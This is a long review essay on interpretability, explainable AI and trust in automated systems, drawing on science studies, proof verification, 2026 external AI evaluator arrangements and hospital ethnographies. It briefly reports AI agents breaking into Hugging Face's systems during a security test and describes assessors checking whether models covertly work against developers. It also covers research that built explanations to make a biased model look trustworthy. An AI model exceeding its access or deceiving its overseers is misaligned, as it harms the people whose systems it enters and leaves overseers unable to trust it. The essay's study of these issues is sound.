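The opposing view draws on feminist science studies. Donna Haraway, one of its founders, rejected the idea that science offers a view from nowhere. She argued that all knowledge is **situated**, meaning that people know things from a particular place in history and society, with particular instruments. The bank's engineer and the refused applicant can each know true things about the loan model that the other is badly placed to notice. Haraway wanted people to say where they are looking from, so that others can hold them accountable. She did not conclude that every account is as good as any other.

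Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, goes further by extending a conclusion from quantum physics to knowledge in general. Light that passes through two narrow slits makes bright and dark bands on a screen, but the bands disappear if experimenters record which slit each particle goes through. Niels Bohr concluded that physicists can't describe such particles apart from the apparatus that measures them. Barad's **agential realism** holds that observer, instrument and object take definite form together, in an encounter Barad calls an "intra-action", rather than existing beforehand as separate things with settled properties. Each arrangement of instruments and people draws a boundary between the observer and the observed, and brings some things into view while excluding others.

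In *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026), Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji of Sony AI dispute three assumptions in explainable AI (XAI): that what needs explaining exists inside the model, that people can discover at least some of it, and that the tools and the person using them barely affect it. They argue that an explanation emerges from the model, the tool, the data, the interpreter and the setting together.

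Morreale and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM, a type of saliency map, encourages people to see it as a lens on relevance that was already there. They compare SHAP to a mirror because it gives a simplified reflection of the model's reasoning. In their view, a probe trained to detect parts of speech draws a boundary, since linguists chose the category and the probe leaves out whatever doesn't fit it. In circuit research, analysts replace parts of the network with more readable units, prune the connections, then group and name what remains. Morreale and colleagues call the result approximations of approximations. They view contrastive explanations, which answer questions of the form "why this and not that?", more favorably. Asking why a bank refused an applicant instead of approving her calls for a different answer than asking why it refused her instead of passing her file to a loan officer,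 so the person asking helps to shape the explanation.

That last point is convincing, but the general argument has two weaknesses. First, recording which slit a particle takes changes the pattern on the screen, whereas recording a network's activity changes nothing, because the program copies the numbers and carries on. Second, Morreale and colleagues don't need the two cases to be physically alike, because Barad offers agential realism as an account of all knowledge, but then the physics is no evidence for their claims about networks.

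Their view that interpreters make explanations also conflicts with two other points they make. They complain that simplified models lose "the model's actual logic", and they cite the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who holds that human and machine abstractions have no common measure. Both points imply that the model has a logic of its own, which people fail to reach. That would be a reason to doubt that anyone can find the explanation, but not a reason to think that interpreters make it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about the same possibility, which they call "alien concepts", and offer only a conjecture that few such concepts matter.

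Morreale and colleagues propose an interface for a program that generates music from written descriptions. In one example, a developer wants to know what the program has learned about "sacred" music. She asks for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then changes "sacred" to "religious", or leaves one region's recordings out of the training data. Several people describe how the sacredness changes, and the interface shows their descriptions side by side without merging them into one answer. She might find that organs and choirs appear only when the training data includes music from a certain region. In another example, a musician looks for passages where interpretability tools give different results, such as a string line that one probe labels as melody and another as accompaniment.

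The interface is speculative, and they have not evaluated it. Displaying disagreement still seems useful, because many of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues studied settled such conflicts by habit. It would help a musician looking for ideas more than a refused applicant, who needs to know which of the competing explanations is wrong. Whether the organs really depend on one region's recordings is a causal question, and the developer could get it wrong no matter how many people took part.

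### Who names a feature

Morreale and colleagues' best evidence concerns the names given to features. They print the texts that most activate some of the language model features that Anthropic researchers had grouped under the label "Michael Jordan". One feature responds more strongly to Indiana Jones than to Michael Jordan, another to Michael Jackson, and a third to air conditioners. The features might still represent the basketball player jointly, since networks often spread a concept over many units, but the label clearly describes each one poorly.

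However, this supports a weaker conclusion than they want. They showed that the label was poor by looking at which texts activate the features, and those texts would be the same whoever looked. So the label could be wrong even though people chose it.

The Jacobian lens moves the choice of label to an earlier stage. Nobody names the "spider" direction by hand, but the lens's labels can only be single tokens from the model's vocabulary, which has separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" but may have none for "sheepdog". The result of the leg-counting test also fits other labels. If the direction stood for arachnids in general, swapping it for "ant" would still change the answer from 8 to 6. Asking what material the animal produces, or whether it has a sting, could help separate the two labels. Such tests narrow the choice, though several labels may always pass.

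### What "global workspace" adds

Gurnee and colleagues also named the whole collection, and this label implies much more. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain consciousness. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read.

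The experiments support the claim that the model uses the lens directions to report on a passage's language and reason about it, but relies on something else to write in that language. In one experiment, a model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along these directions. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

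The borrowed name also suggests separate processors, competition for entry, broadcast to the whole system, and consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues say that they don't claim the full architecture and take no position on subjective experience. The association with consciousness is still hard to avoid. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens by discussing the part of the reader's own brain activity that is "consciously accessible".

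Anthropic invited outside responses and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of them Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, split the claim into three of increasing strength:

| Claim | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Some representations are available for report and reasoning | Strong support |
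| Those representations form one unified stream | Suggestive evidence, not yet convincing |
| The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes | Important features, such as separate modules, not shown |

Butlin and colleagues also question the method. The lens picks out directions that have large effects on the model's output, so it would be unsurprising if those directions also influenced much of the network. They might do so by unrelated routes and have little else in common. This is a good objection to the word "workspace", but it doesn't undermine the spider result.

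The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark. They have a stake in it, since it extends their theory to a new kind of system. But they note that a language model lacks the self-sustaining loops of activity they consider central in the brain, and that it has no body and no lasting memory of events. They also wanted proof that information enters the workspace all at once, as it does in people.

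People with less stake in the results have examined parts of the work. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, although he too wrote at Anthropic's invitation. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The name did lead to new experiments. Dehaene and Naccache suggested tests that psychologists use on people, and the Anthropic team adapted several. In one, the model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country other than the one implied. Suppressing the "France" direction in the earlier layers of the workspace made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. Researchers who had called the same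 directions a "word buffer" would probably not have thought of this test, though the theory did not guarantee its result.

### What could have come out otherwise

In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking separates three issues that people tend to conflate when they argue about construction in science. The first is contingency, or whether an equally successful science could have reached different results. The second is what he calls nominalism, the view that people sort the world into kinds rather than finding it already sorted. The third is whether a belief lasts because of the evidence or because of outside causes, such as the standing of those who hold it. A person can accept that a result was unavoidable once someone asked the question and still think that people created its categories.

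The change from 8 to 6 was inevitable given that model, prompt and swap. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on Claude because Anthropic keeps the weights private, but this limits who can check the result without changing it. The structure inside the model, however, was contingent on training. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished assistant while it was still processing the message. In the earlier version, it showed only words such as "pain" and "feels". Anthropic could have trained the model differently, and researchers would then have found something else. The developers therefore made this structure, and it existed before any interpreter looked.

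Dehaene and Naccache suspect that any system that has to reason flexibly will develop a workspace. If they are right, it was close to inevitable that these models would develop one. Testing the idea would take many models with different designs, but most of the published experiments were on Claude, and the replications on open models cover only some of the findings.

Nominalism has a stronger case. The directions the lens finds account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that their limit on how many directions count at once is somewhat arbitrary. They focused on what the model can put into words because theories of consciousness treat report as important. An engineer who wanted to know how the model breaks lines at the right width would need another description, because the model tracks line length when it continues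 a text, but the lens shows no numbers until someone asks the model for the count.

It is too early to say much about Hacking's third issue. If "workspace" becomes the usual term, Anthropic's prominence may be as much the reason as the evidence.

A causal effect can therefore be independent of the observer even though people choose its label, its level of description and their reason for caring about it. Neither side would accept this as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the reader, but they think every useful explanation approximates one correct account, whose features are real. They would say that the label "spider" is right or wrong, and that calling it a choice confuses our present ignorance with the facts. To defend this, they need a way to choose between accounts that fit the same activity at different levels of detail, and their definition of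 faithfulness doesn't provide one.

Morreale and colleagues would refuse to separate the effect from the choices. They could say that there was no "effect of spider" until someone built the lens, defined the swap and chose the model's top answer as the measure. Treating the effect as given also hides the responsibility of the people who set it up. They are right that people made every one of those decisions. But Gurnee and colleagues, who made them all and hoped the swaps would work, still saw about three in ten fail on their best models.

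## What trust in an automated system rests on

Gurnee and colleagues could test their claim about spiders and ants because they had the network and could alter it. A judge, a doctor or a loan applicant usually can't do this. Much of explainable AI (XAI) rests on the hope that such people can still decide whether to trust a model if they see the reasons for its outputs. Trust is the willingness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is deserving that trust. People sometimes trust bad models and distrust good ones, so an explanation that raises trust may do harm.

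### Snow in the background

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the attribution method LIME. They argued that people won't use a model they don't trust, and that an explanation lets them use what they already know to judge its predictions. For example, a doctor who sees that a model diagnosed flu because of sneezing and a headache can judge whether those are good reasons.

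In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the model answered "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow or the background. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

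The explanations lowered trust in a bad model, as they should have. But there was no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had also picked people who knew that a model can learn an accidental pattern.

In another of their experiments, paid online workers without that training compared two programs for sorting texts into Christian and atheist. The first program scored 94.0 per cent on test data from the same source as its training data, but 57.3 per cent on newly collected web pages. The second scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. The worse program therefore had the higher score on the usual test, but most workers who saw explanations picked the better one. The worse program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with religion, a fault that is easy to recognise once an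 explanation shows it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations to make a bad model look good. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail-decision program should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the program to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use. They also wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

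| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Same prediction as the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third imitation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Rules that never mention race can imitate a model that uses it, because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. In the simplest case, two inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are always equal. The model predicts 1 when *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0, and the explanation is that it predicts 1 when *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0. The explanation matches every prediction but misdescribes the computation, because the model never uses *x*<sub>1</sub>.

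Only about ten students saw each version, so the gap between 70 and 88 per cent may be chance, though the gap between 9 and 88 is too wide for that. The link between the students' verdicts and the model's trustworthiness is less clear. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if people who see it reach a different verdict from people who see the real model, so their measure of whether the model deserves trust is also a poll. The students also judged the facts the model used rather than its results. A model that followed the third set of rules would treat 98.2 per cent of defendants as the bad model did, and most students would apparently have approved it.

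The second imitation kept trust low because it included race and gender. So explanations can work as Ribeiro and colleagues hoped, provided that whoever writes them doesn't hide the important facts. The students could not tell which kind they had been given. Six others could ask the system for different explanations of the same model, and only one would have deployed it. Six people are too few to prove much, but being able to ask questions probably helps.

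### Where the trust goes

The standard argument in science and technology studies (STS) is that an explanation moves trust from the machine to the people who vouch for the explanation. A refused loan applicant, for example, can't check the bank's model, and the bank offers her an explanation instead. To find out whether the explanation is faithful, she would need access to the model and probably an expert to examine it. She therefore relies on the bank, its software supplier or an auditor to tell her that the explanation is sound.

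Historians have made similar arguments about science. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Shapin wrote that seventeenth-century English naturalists, who could repeat few of one another's observations, relied on the word of gentlemen. People assumed that a gentleman's wealth and sense of honour left him little reason to lie. Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numerical rules when outsiders doubt their judgement. A bank may send out charts of input scores for the same reason.

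Moving trust from a model to the people who vouch for its explanation can be a real improvement, even though most people can't check the explanation themselves. One competent critic who can check it may expose a fault for everyone else. The people who vouch for it may also be easier to assess than the model, for example if they have a long record of being right. Computer scientists have argued about this for decades in the case of mathematical proof, which seems to be the one kind of explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

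### What "proven" meant for VIPER

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that such proofs would never play the role in software that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose errors. Nobody reads a verification, because it is long and dull. De Millo and his colleagues added that real programs keep changing and that specifications are often too complex to state easily. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to prove their programs correct, called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages.

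The Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie's main test case in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) is VIPER, a microprocessor that a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. The designers described the chip at several levels of detail, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. The ideal was a proof that each level matched the one above it. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, used a theorem-proving program called HOL to prove the first match and part of the next. For the lowest levels, the laboratory relied on less formal arguments and on simulating a large selection of cases.

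Promotional material nevertheless presented VIPER as a chip with a proof that it met its specification. Cohn herself had warned against reading too much into such claims. A proof concerns a description of a chip, not the physical chip, and it can't show that the specification meets users' needs. In 1990 reviewers working for NASA concluded that engineers had simulated and informally checked the design at length but had not formally verified it. Others thought this standard was too strict. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, objected that if only machine-checked deductions count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven.

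Charter Technologies, a small company with a licence to sell VIPER, found few buyers. In 1991 it sued the Ministry, alleging that the claims about proof had misled it. The Ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before the High Court could hear it, so no judge ruled on what a proof is. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that such a dispute would reach the courts.

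VIPER fits the STS argument well. Buyers could not read Cohn's proof, so they could rely on the word "proven" only as far as they trusted the people who used it. The experts also disagreed about what the word meant, which is a case of interpretative flexibility. But they had much less room to disagree about what Cohn had done. She stated in published papers which levels her proof connected, and anyone with the training could compare those papers with the sales material. The NASA reviewers did so, and their conclusion would have been useful even to a buyer who couldn't follow the proof.

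### A smaller thing to trust

Supporters of verification answer the complaint that nobody reads the proofs by having a program check them. That program may contain mistakes too, so its designers try to keep the part that must be correct very small. Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) describes how the computer scientist Robin Milner and his colleagues did this in the 1970s with Edinburgh LCF. Only one protected part of the software, the kernel, can create a theorem, and only by applying rules of inference to axioms or existing theorems. A mistake elsewhere may stop the system from finding a proof but can't make it accept an invalid one.

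A doubter still has to trust the kernel. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, notes that this design produces no certificate that anyone could check separately. A rival design, based on an idea of the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, writes out the whole proof so that a small independent program can check it. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system that proves properties of machine-language programs and requires people to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code. A competent programmer could read that in a few days, and several programmers who distrusted one another could each read it.

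This seems to have made software more trustworthy as well as more trusted. In *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, Recto (2020) argues that De Millo and colleagues got a lot right but were too pessimistic, since researchers have verified substantial systems. His examples are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). In 2011 a team led by the computer scientist John Regehr reported tests of many compilers that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proofs. They fed the compilers randomly generated programs and found errors in every one, including the unverified parts of CompCert, but they found no wrong translations in its verified part after about six years of computing time.

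Even with a small kernel, some things must be taken on trust. The kernel can have a fault, as that of the proof assistant Isabelle once did, the axioms can contradict one another, and the specification can be wrong. The course notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describe the aim as "not to abolish trust, but to concentrate it". HOL already had a kernel of Milner's type, but a reliable kernel couldn't settle the dispute over VIPER, which was about levels of the design that Cohn's proof didn't cover.

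This idea could apply only in part to explanation methods. Logicians agree on what a valid step in a proof is, so a short program can check one, but nobody has an equally exact definition of an "important" input. Counterfactuals come closest to being checkable in this way, since a very short program can rerun the model with the changed figure. The applicant would then have to trust only that the program ran the same model that was used to refuse her application.

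### The certainty trough

If people trust a system because someone vouches for it, it is useful to know who best understands its faults. MacKenzie proposed an answer in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who built these systems knew how far the published accuracy figures depended on assumptions and a limited number of test flights. Officials who planned around the missiles mostly took the figures as facts, while supporters of manned bombers, a rival weapon, doubted them. In MacKenzie's account, uncertainty about a technology is high among its makers, lower among committed users, who are further from the work, and high again among opponents, who are further still. MacKenzie called the dip among committed users the **certainty trough**.

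LIME's history fits the first part of the curve. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in the original paper that their method can't explain some models. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", highlighting parts of the picture won't show why. They also warned that the simple formula LIME fits may misrepresent a model that behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained. A compliance officer who files hundreds of LIME's charts has probably never seen either warning.

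In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the certainty trough on climate models, using interviews and years of fieldwork, mainly at a large research centre in Colorado. She found that modellers weren't reliably more doubtful than the people who used their results. They had put years into their models, and some admitted they could slip into treating the simulated atmosphere as the real one. They also had professional reasons to play down faults in front of outsiders. Some of the sharpest critics were atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations and knew the models well but hadn't built them. These findings don't bear on whether the climate is warming.

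Lahsen also questioned the distinction between makers and users. A climate model is too big for any one person to understand, so each modeller relies on parts that colleagues wrote, much as an outside user would. This applies even more to neural networks, because nobody wrote the rule that the network learned. The engineers MacKenzie studied doubted the accuracy figures because they knew how the guidance worked, and the developers of a language model mostly lack this knowledge. The two studies suggest asking people who are close enough to a system to see its faults but have little invested in the result.

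### Judging the people who checked

Aviation regulators have faced the same difficulty for much longer. By convention, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be so unlikely that it happens less than once in a billion flying hours. Tests can't establish this. After *n* hours without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence only that

failure rate < 3 ÷ *n* per hour, approximately

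To get below one in a billion, *n* must be about three billion hours, which would take 100 aircraft about 3,400 years of continuous flying. Regulators therefore depend on engineers' analysis and judgement, and have too few staff to repeat most of it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of its checking of aircraft to the manufacturers' own engineers. The sociologist John Downer argued in *Trust and Technology* (2010) that officials cope by judging the people instead of the machine. They can't tell whether an engine analysis is right, but they can judge whether the engineer who signed it is competent and honest. On Downer's account, this turns a technical question into a social one, although the certificate still reads as a finding about the aircraft.

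In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that airliners are extremely safe mainly because manufacturers change their designs slowly and have learned from a long series of accidents over an enormous number of flights. He gives less credit to the practice of judging people. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are evidence of what can go wrong with delegation. By then, Boeing itself appointed the employees who did the regulator's checking. A congressional investigation in 2020 criticised conflicts of interest in that arrangement and found that Boeing had withheld important information from the regulator.

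AI developers release new models every few months, so the models have no long record of service, and trust depends more on the people who vouch for them. Hospitals and firms that buy AI systems face a similar problem.

### Who vouches for AI systems in 2026

A developer vouches for its own model when it publishes a system card. Anthropic also writes risk reports and asks outsiders to review them, including METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". A reader who accepts the conclusion because of the review is therefore relying on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's evidence.

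METR disclosed compromises it made in producing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and readers can allow for them only because it did. It gave companies the option of dropping out silently, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could neither defend solidly nor connect closely to its main assessment.

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The STS argument usually traces trust as far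 as the outside experts, but here trust also depended on automated systems that the experts could only partly check.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". More than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a White House accord agreeing to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and each company picks its own auditor.

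Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the signatories' condition about other business, although a paid auditor with commercial ties isn't necessarily wrong. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. METR is the more reassuring choice, partly because it had already publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence.

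Companies and evaluators also argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it removes confidential information. Both sides' concerns are reasonable, since the same facts may show how a model works and how risky it is.

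OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees warier of talking to evaluators, and Lahsen's and MacKenzie's work suggests evaluators need those conversations.

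OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to freely |
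| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including their raw written reasoning | No published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

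Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, says that the assessments aren't independent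 at all.

The harshest verdict leaves out some useful terms in these agreements. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, but OpenAI doesn't pay them. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Such terms help readers judge how much a favourable report is worth, though they don't make a model safer by themselves. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment had no way to make that judgement.

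Goodfire's work depends more on interpretability than any other assessor's, and its role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks much like contract work, and quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for the work is OpenAI's own researchers. Helping them may well be the best use of interpretability tools for now, since engineers can act on a lead even if it later turns out to be wrong. But few outsiders could check a public assurance based on Goodfire's reading of a network's internal activity. Most would have to trust Goodfire, its methods and OpenAI's choice of what to show it.

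These assessors work for separate organisations, whereas in aviation the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on an airliner. However, the assessors have less power than an aviation regulator, which can refuse to let an aircraft fly, because they can only publish what their agreements allow. Months inside a company may also draw assessors into its way of thinking, as Lahsen's modellers were drawn into theirs. Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, so at the end of November the public could judge the terms of its assessment but not the findings.

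## How people at work come to trust or ignore machine-learning systems

Unlike outside assessors, whose main job is to examine AI models, a doctor or nurse who receives a model's output usually can't examine the model and may have only minutes to act. Ethnographers, who observe people in their own setting over long periods, have studied how people use these outputs in a few hospitals and companies. The hospital studies suggest that people can work with an unexplained model if they can check its output against the patient in front of them.

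### A sepsis alarm without reasons

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, about one in five patients developed it, and about one in ten of those died there. An earlier warning system at Duke had failed. It sent more than 100 pop-up messages a day about some patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of them.

Its replacement, Sepsis Watch, is a neural network that reads patients' records and estimates their risk of sepsis every hour. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the two-and-a-half-year project. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist and co-author, had separate funding to study how people used the system. The research included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observation. A nurse from the hospital's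 rapid response team watches the results on a tablet. If a patient's score passes 60 per cent, the nurse phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. At that threshold, only about one in five flagged patients turned out to have sepsis.

The developers made no deliberate effort to explain the scores. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause. The developers also pointed out that doctors act on blood tests without knowing exactly how a laboratory produces the results. That comparison is only partly fair, because regulators check laboratory tests, while Sendak and colleagues admit that regulation of machine learning in hospitals was still at an early stage.

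The team tried to earn trust in other ways. They trained the model on Duke's own records and showed doctors cases it had caught and missed. Clinicians helped choose the data and set the threshold. Four of them tried the system for three months before the launch, and staff then trained nurses individually during their shifts. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on medicine labels, warned against treating the score as a diagnosis and stated that the model does not explain its scores. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, set up an outside safety board and discussed switching the system off if it didn't help. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, Elish reports that several doctors told her it was best to avoid the term "AI" with other doctors and to say "predictive analytics".

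Even after all this preparation, the nurses' phone calls to doctors were difficult. A nurse now had to call a higher-ranking doctor about a patient she might never have seen, because of a computer's score. According to the press report *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion, and the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer when they asked why the system had flagged someone.

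In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' response **repair work**. A new system disrupts the habits and relationships that a workplace depends on, and somebody has to mend them before the system can be useful. The nurses worked out how to present a risk score tactfully to someone above them in the hierarchy. They also used their knowledge of the team's schedules, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes. They began reading the patient's full record before calling, a step nobody had planned, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations tend to overlook and undervalue such work.

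Doctors using Sepsis Watch got explanations from the nurses. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output may not need an explanation but a clinical decision does, and that getting from one to the other takes a lot of work. The nurses gave reasons to think that a patient was ill, which may not have been what produced the model's score. These reasons are arguably more useful for deciding on treatment than an account of the model, because the doctor can check a fever or a blood result. They would be of little use to an engineer checking whether the model had learned something spurious.

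The evidence that Duke's approach worked is limited. Sendak and colleagues built the system they describe, and they wrote before the trial's results were reported. They think clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later, but they give no figures. Duke may also be unusual, since Sendak and colleagues (2020) wrote elsewhere that hospitals rarely succeed in making machine learning part of routine care.

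Staff elsewhere do look at sepsis alerts. The American Medical Association reports that a different tool produced alerts on nearly 32,000 cases at five hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia over two years. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90 per cent of these and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent. Clinicians also need to be free to disagree with an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert that reportedly almost led staff in Nevada to give a dialysis patient unsuitable intravenous fluids, before a clinician intervened.

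### Three departments with unexplained tools

Doctors at Duke heard about a score from a colleague who had already read the patient's record, whereas radiologists often get a result straight from the software after forming their own judgment. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied this in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews.

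Each of the three departments had its own neural-network tool. In published tests, the tools had performed about as well as radiologists. None of them gave reasons for its results, and in every department the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most cases.

| Lebovitz and colleagues' findings | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans, viewable in many ways | Mammograms, four flat and four three-dimensional | One X-ray of the hand |
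| What the tool displayed | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age, already entered in the report |
| Radiologists' own uncertainty | High | High | Lower |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone-age cases among 40 to 50 others |
| What radiologists did | Investigated results and often used them | Glanced at results and mostly dismissed them | Puzzled over results but did not investigate them |

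The lung specialists zoomed in on each circle the AI tool had drawn, scrolled through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this AI interrogation. One doctor examined three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another refused to finish a report until she had tried to get a missing AI result, because the tool sometimes found something real that she had overlooked.

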